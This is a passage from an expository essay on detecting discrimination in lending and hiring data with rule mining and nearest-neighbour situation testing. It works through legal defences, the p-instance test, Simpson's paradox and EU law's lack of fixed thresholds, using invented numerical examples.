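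The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

Redlining can still be illegal. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a legal blog, adopting a neutral criterion as a proxy for race still counts as intentional discrimination under the Act, and the rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act or state laws. But a complainant who has to prove intent needs more than a mined rule and a census figure, because these can show how many black applicants a lender refused but not why it chose the postcode.

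It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the changes, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League, which is a civil rights organisation, and an association of community developers sued the CFPB in a federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. The suit is the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

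## The employer's defence: a job that requires truck driving

An employer whose practice disadvantages a protected group can still win by justifying the practice. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini model this stage with a dispute over jobs in New York. A woman alleges that a company discriminates against female applicants, and she has a mined rule with a high extended lift to support her:

sex = female, city = New York → not hired

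The employer replies that it turns down people who cannot drive a truck, whatever their sex, because the job requires it:

drives trucks = no, city = New York → not hired

If hardly any of the women drive trucks, the employer's rule might account for hers.

### What the employer has to justify

Under EU law, the employer must show that its practice serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. Delivering furniture is a legitimate aim, and a driving requirement is a sensible way to choose people who will drive the truck. The same requirement would be much harder to defend for warehouse staff who don't drive.

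Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini call truck driving a "genuine occupational requirement" and treat the American term "business necessity" as a synonym. Lawyers usually give the first term a narrower meaning. According to an account of German law on vLex, a legal database, unequal treatment because of a protected characteristic is lawful if the characteristic itself is a genuine and determining requirement of the job, the objective is legitimate and the requirement is proportionate. *Algorithmic Bias*, a conference tutorial by Hajian, Bonchi and Castillo (2016), gives the standard example of a male actor to play a male character. Driving a truck is not a protected characteristic, so this employer needs the broader defence of objective justification, or business necessity in the United States.

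An employer may have to prepare both defences, because a complainant can allege direct and indirect discrimination together. In *Mitchell v. Jones Truck Lines, Inc.*, Judge Gibbons (1990) recounts that Evelyn Mitchell alleged both after she applied at the company's Memphis terminal in 1983 and it refused to hire her as a long-distance driver.

### Measuring the defence

In the strict version of the test, a PD rule A, B → C is an instance of a PND rule D, B → C if nearly everyone in the protected group meets condition D, and people who meet D are refused at least as often as the protected group. The 2010 article relaxes both conditions with a number p between 0 and 1. The PD rule is a p-instance if D is a legitimate ground for the decision and

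conf(A, B → D) ≥ p

conf(D, B → C) ≥ p · conf(A, B → C).

Hajian and colleagues supply figures for the truck dispute:

| Rule | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Women in New York → not hired | 58% |
| People in New York who don't drive trucks → not hired | 81% |
| Women in New York → don't drive trucks | 91% |

The first condition holds for any p up to 0.91. The second holds for any p up to 1, because 0.81 is larger than 0.58. The woman's rule is therefore a 0.91-instance of the employer's.

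In the illustrative style used earlier, the test takes one clause:

```
explained(A, B, C, D, P) :-
    legitimate(D),
    share(A, B, D, S), S >= P,
    rule(A, B, C, F1),
    rule([], [D|B], C, F2), F2 >= P * F1.
```

`share` holds the proportion of the protected group that meets D, and `[D|B]` adds D to the context. The program can calculate everything here except `legitimate(D)`, which a person has to enter.

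The employer would use the result to argue, roughly, that the women did better than expected from the driving requirement alone. It refuses 81% of all non-drivers, and 91% of the women are non-drivers. If it had treated those women like other non-drivers, it would have refused at least 74% of all the women (0.91 × 0.81), but it refused 58%.

The complainant can make a good argument from the same three numbers. If 91% of the women don't drive trucks and the company refused only 58% of the women, then it hired at least 33% of the women even though they don't drive trucks. A company that hires so many non-drivers will struggle to show that driving is necessary. It may answer that these women took office jobs, but then the records mix different kinds of work, and both sides should recalculate for the driving jobs alone.

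She may also be one of the 9% of women who drive trucks, in which case the defence does not apply to her. Sometimes a rejected group is especially likely to meet the requirement. Hajian and colleagues mention a 1991 British case in which an employer did not interview Chinese applicants for a job that required fluent Mandarin.

### A high p does not rule out discrimination

*Discrimination Discovery*, a set of lecture slides from the German research institute MPI-SWS, states that there is no discrimination if p is close to 1. The example of an invented company with 100 female and 100 male applicants shows that this is wrong.

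| | Drive trucks | Don't drive trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Women refused | 6 of 10 | 54 of 90 |
| Men refused | 0 of 90 | 0 of 10 |

This company ignores driving when it hires. It refuses 60% of women, whether or not they drive, and hires every man. Yet the rule about women is a 0.9-instance of the rule about non-drivers, because 90% of the women are non-drivers and the company refuses 54 of the 100 non-drivers (54%, which is exactly 0.9 × 60%).

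The test fails here because nearly all the non-drivers are women, so the refusal rate for non-drivers mostly reflects how often the company refuses women. Comparing women and men with the same driving ability would immediately reveal the discrimination. Among non-drivers, the company refuses 60% of women and no men. Among drivers, the women's extended lift is 10, since the company refuses 60% of them and only 6% of drivers overall. The mining program can extract the rules for this comparison if each group has enough people, and an investigator should look at those rules before accepting any p.

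This weakness matters for the authors' main finding about the defence. They report that the vast majority of discriminatory rules in the German credit data were instances or p-instances of some PND rule, and they conclude that prima facie evidence of discrimination is, "fortunately", extremely difficult to characterise.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the finding. The file's errors make it unsuitable for judging the bank, and three problems would remain even if the records were perfect.

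The finding concerns "some PND rule", while the defence requires a rule whose condition is legitimate. A rule can pass both numerical conditions even though its own condition is unlawful. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required a high school diploma for unskilled work, which excluded black applicants. Such a requirement could easily pass both numerical conditions, but the company lost because it had not shown that the diploma was related to the work. Even a requirement based on state law may not help, because US federal regulations (eCFR) bar employers from defending themselves by citing state restrictions on the employment of minors that are stricter for one sex.

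The search also gives the respondent many chances to find an excuse. With 20 attributes, most small groups of refused people will share some combination of housing, savings and job history, and one combination that fits is enough. A lawyer who searches thousands of conditions can find an excuse by chance, just as an analyst who searches thousands of rules can find a gap by chance.

Finally, the conclusion conflates two stages of a case. A complainant who has a strong rule may already have shifted the burden of proof, and the truck requirement belongs to the employer's rebuttal. At most, the finding shows that respondents can usually offer some reply. The paper suggests that a complainant could show that *no* PND rule accounts for hers, but this is a very demanding standard that the law doesn't require.

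In later work, Bonchi, Hajian and two co-authors (2015) try to measure how much of a disadvantage a requirement explains. They build a network whose nodes are attribute values, such as "female" or "no truck licence". An arrow runs from one node to another if the first comes earlier and makes the second more likely. The program then takes many random walks from "female" and counts how many end at a good or a bad outcome. If 1,000 walks end in refusal and 700 of them pass through "no truck licence", the requirement explains 70% of the disadvantage.

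This is more informative than p because it leaves a remainder that the employer still has to explain. But it depends heavily on the arrows being right. An earlier event can make a later one more likely without causing it, for instance when an unrecorded factor causes both.

### Simpson's paradox

A respondent can also argue that the complainant has added together decisions that belong apart. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini take their example from a 1975 study by Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The following numbers are invented, but they have the same structure:

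| | Women refused | Men refused |
|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Department 2 | 60 of 80 (75%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| University | 65 of 100 (65%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

Across the university, women are refused more often than men, with an extended lift of 1.24 and a risk ratio of 1.63. Within each department, however, women are refused slightly less often than men. The overall gap arises because most women applied to the department that refuses most applicants. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

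According to the paper, the department figures are the right ones to use if a separate committee in each department made the decisions. No committee here treated women worse, so none is at fault. This seems right about the committees.

But the department is a fair basis for comparison partly because applicants chose it themselves. If the table instead described promotions in a company that had assigned most of its women to department 2, comparing within departments would hide the decision that harmed them. The table would be identical in both cases, so the analyst has to know how people came to be in each department. Even at the university, a complainant might ask why the department that women prefer has so few places.

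Separating the figures can also help a complainant, as it did with the ten invented loans at the beginning.

### Comparing people who are alike

Both defences rely on the same weakness in group rates. The women and men being compared may differ in ways that matter for the decision. MPI-SWS warns that a respondent can therefore challenge such figures in court. A long list of rules about overlapping groups also gives no overall description of who suffered discrimination.

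Luong, Ruggieri and Turini responded in 2011 with a method based on situation testing. In a situation test, investigators send out pairs of people who are as alike as possible except for the protected trait, for instance to apply for the same job, and compare how the employer treats them. The 2011 method looks for such pairs in existing records. For each woman who was refused, it works as follows:

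1. Choose the attributes that may lawfully affect the decision, and use them to measure how similar two people are. For numbers such as income, the program puts every attribute on a common scale and takes the difference. For categories such as housing, it checks only whether the two people match.
2. Find the *k* women most similar to her and the *k* men most similar to her.
3. Calculate the share of each group that was refused, and subtract the men's share from the women's.
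4. Flag her case if the difference reaches a threshold *t*.

With *k* = 4, suppose three of the four women and one of the four men were refused. The difference is 75% − 25% = 50 percentage points, so any threshold up to 0.5 would flag her case. But four neighbours are very few. If the four refusals fell at random among these eight people, the women would receive at least three of them 24% of the time. A larger *k* reduces this problem but brings in people who resemble her less.

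Choosing *t* is no easier. MPI-SWS attributes a threshold of 5 percentage points to Britain's Sex Discrimination Act of 1975. The Act as passed contained no such number. Its test was whether the proportion of women who could comply with a requirement was "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men.

Once the program has flagged individual cases, it can look for what they have in common. It trains a simple classifier, such as a decision tree, on the protected group alone to distinguish flagged people from the rest. The classifier gives an overall description of the flagged cases, which the separate rules lack.

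According to MPI-SWS, 60% of the non-single women in the German credit data had a difference of at least 10 points. The flagged women tended to want small loans, and either to be paying in many instalments or to have lived at their address only briefly. Younger people also fared worse than middle-aged and older ones. These results are weak evidence because the file contains errors, but they show how the method turns hundreds of individual comparisons into a short description that a lawyer could check.

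Luong, Ruggieri and Turini also used the flags to prevent discrimination by new software. Before training a classifier on US census data on income, they changed the flagged refusals to approvals. Discrimination at the 10-point threshold fell substantially, while accuracy fell slightly. Some of that accuracy may have been lost only because the classifier didn't reproduce unfair decisions in the test data, which they had left unchanged.

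Nearest neighbours are a clear improvement on group averages, and they would detect the company that hired every man. But in the first step, the analyst must still decide whether truck driving is a lawful criterion. If the analyst accepts it, the program compares a woman who can't drive with men who can't drive; otherwise, it may compare the same woman with experienced drivers, which can change the result completely.

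Even a lawful criterion may reflect earlier discrimination. If other firms have refused for years to give women driving jobs, a capable woman will have less experience than a man of equal ability. Matching on experience pairs her with less capable men, so treating her the same as them could still be unfair. Investigators who run a live test can avoid much of this by writing the two CVs themselves, but an analyst of old records has to rely on the information already recorded.

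### From an algorithm to an investigation

Romei, Ruggieri and Turini (2013), in *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation*, applied the method to real decisions about research funding, looking for gender discrimination in a set of research proposals. Social scientists usually study such questions with regression, which estimates how sex is related to the outcome while holding other factors constant. This tests one suspicion across the whole dataset. Romei and colleagues first used data mining to find contexts in which women might have been treated unfairly, then used regression to test whether the gaps in those contexts were significant.

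Combining the techniques makes sense, since each does well what the other does badly. But the regression is less independent than it sounds if it uses the same proposals that suggested the context.

Romei and colleagues also drew a general procedure from the case study, which Ruggieri and Turini summarised three years later in *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery* (KDD is short for knowledge discovery in databases). The paper argues that most researchers in the field were inventing algorithms, and that lawyers and practitioners would not accept the results without experiments on real data, methods that comply with legal rules and ethical principles, and an established process around the algorithm.

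In their process, the analyst first divides the columns of a table of applicants into protected traits, the decision, and "control" attributes that could plausibly justify the decision. She then runs the neighbour comparison with several values of *k*, trains a classifier on the flagged cases, and examines its best rules in detail. Legal or subject experts help at several stages. Ruggieri and Turini recommend giving up some accuracy for a model small enough for these experts to understand, and they want laws or regulators to support the choice of *t*. They also acknowledge that earlier work relied on simple associations and that the field had begun to recognise that causal analysis is important.

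This position is more modest and more convincing than the earlier hope of letting a program represent the respondent's arguments. Hajian and colleagues go further and maintain that any legally valid proof of discrimination requires evidence of causation. A prima facie case in the EU doesn't require that much, but the complainant will eventually have to argue about causation.

### Why EU law has no formula

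Regulators may be unable to supply the thresholds that Ruggieri and Turini want. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that EU discrimination law deliberately avoids fixed numbers. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a gap must be, which evidence to admit and what counts as a justification. Their decisions depend on the type of harm, whether a minority is affected and the history of the country concerned. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality". They add that courts rarely use statistical tests, and that when courts do use them, the tests contradict one another.

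A European user of LP2DD will seldom find an official value of α to enter. The `legitimate(D)` line is even harder to fill in, because a court may accept truck driving as a requirement for one job and reject it for another at the same company.

Wachter and colleagues still see a place for statistics in court. They worry that people have usually complained because something seemed obviously unfair, while someone rejected by an algorithm may never learn that others were treated better. They also worry that, without common standards, a company can choose whichever fairness measure makes its system look best. Both concerns support searching records as Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini propose.

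They suggest a measure called conditional demographic disparity as a common starting point. It compares the protected group's share of the people refused with its share of the people accepted, first overall and then among people who are alike in some relevant respect. In the invented university, women are 62% of those refused and 37% of those admitted. Within department 1, they are 17% of those refused and 21% of those admitted, and within department 2 the shares are 79% and 83%, so the disparity disappears.

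Publishing both sets of figures would make it harder for either side to show a court only the figures that favour it. Someone must still decide whether the department, or the ability to drive a truck, is a proper basis for comparison, and Wachter and colleagues would leave that to the judge.
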